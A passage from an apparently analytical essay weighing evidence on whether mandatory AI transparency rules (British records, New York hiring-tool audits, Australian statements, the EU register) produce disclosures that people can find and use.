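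The best evidence concerns obligation, because the British template existed both before and after its use became mandatory. Departments published almost nothing while it was voluntary, and publication rose sharply once it was required. The increase is so large that a few uncounted older records would hardly matter. But the obligation came at the same time as a new repository and staff who chased departments, so its separate effect is unknown. The approach may also work less well for companies, because a minister can call a department's top official but has no such authority over a software vendor.

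Specifying precisely what to disclose seems to help mainly once an organisation has decided, or been compelled, to disclose. Most large developers still leave more than half of the index's detailed indicators unanswered. In New York, the exact formula made the published audits comparable, and auditors could check them, but it did not lead the remaining employers to publish any.

The evidence on enforcement is thinner. The Comptroller's review suggests that poor documents persist when officials don't check them properly. It doesn't show how many more employers would publish if the department did check, because some of those that published nothing had nothing to publish. Better enforcement would first require a way to tell these employers from those that failed to comply. New York could require every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, why. The AI Act's register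 similarly lets outsiders see which providers judged that their systems pose no significant risk.

A regulator could test the two routes by giving 100 banks a general duty to describe their scoring tools, giving another 100 the same duty with a detailed form, and inspecting a random half of each group. After a year, it could compare what the banks published and how much of it was correct. Until someone runs such a test, the main evidence that legislation produces more disclosure than standards is the British before-and-after figures, which come from a case that combined the two.

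### Whether published documents help anyone understand a decision

These numbers arguably count documents without showing whether people can find or use them, and the New York study strongly supports this objection. Students trained for the task often failed to find a document within 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for notices and 19 for audits. Of the items they thought might be audits, 31% were audits. None of the audit reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned what types of data the tool used. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

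Australian government departments have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many of the statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

In March 2026 the British government evaluated how well its records increase public understanding and trust, but the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes the outcome only as "insights" for future work. The evaluation relied on analysing published records. This method can reveal jargon and empty fields, but testing whether people understand a record requires asking them to use it.

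Defenders of publication can reply that disclosures have readers other than ordinary applicants. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 possible problems because they had documents to compare with the rules. Journalists can search 136 British records for tools that affect benefit claims. Disclosure may also change behaviour before anyone reads what is disclosed. One employer told the New York researchers that it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in the city to comply with the law. It is unclear whether applicants gained from that, since nobody audits human recruiters for bias in the same way.

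This reply is fairly convincing for transparency but not for explainability. The refused applicant would learn from a New York audit how often the loan-scoring tool passes women compared with men, and from a British-style record what data it uses and who is responsible for it. The index comes closest to covering individual outputs with an indicator on whether users can see the intermediate text a model generates before it answers, but that text may not reflect the model's actual reasons. None of these documents would mention her two missed payments. A letter that did would rightly be private, so even a very useful explanation would add nothing to these counts.
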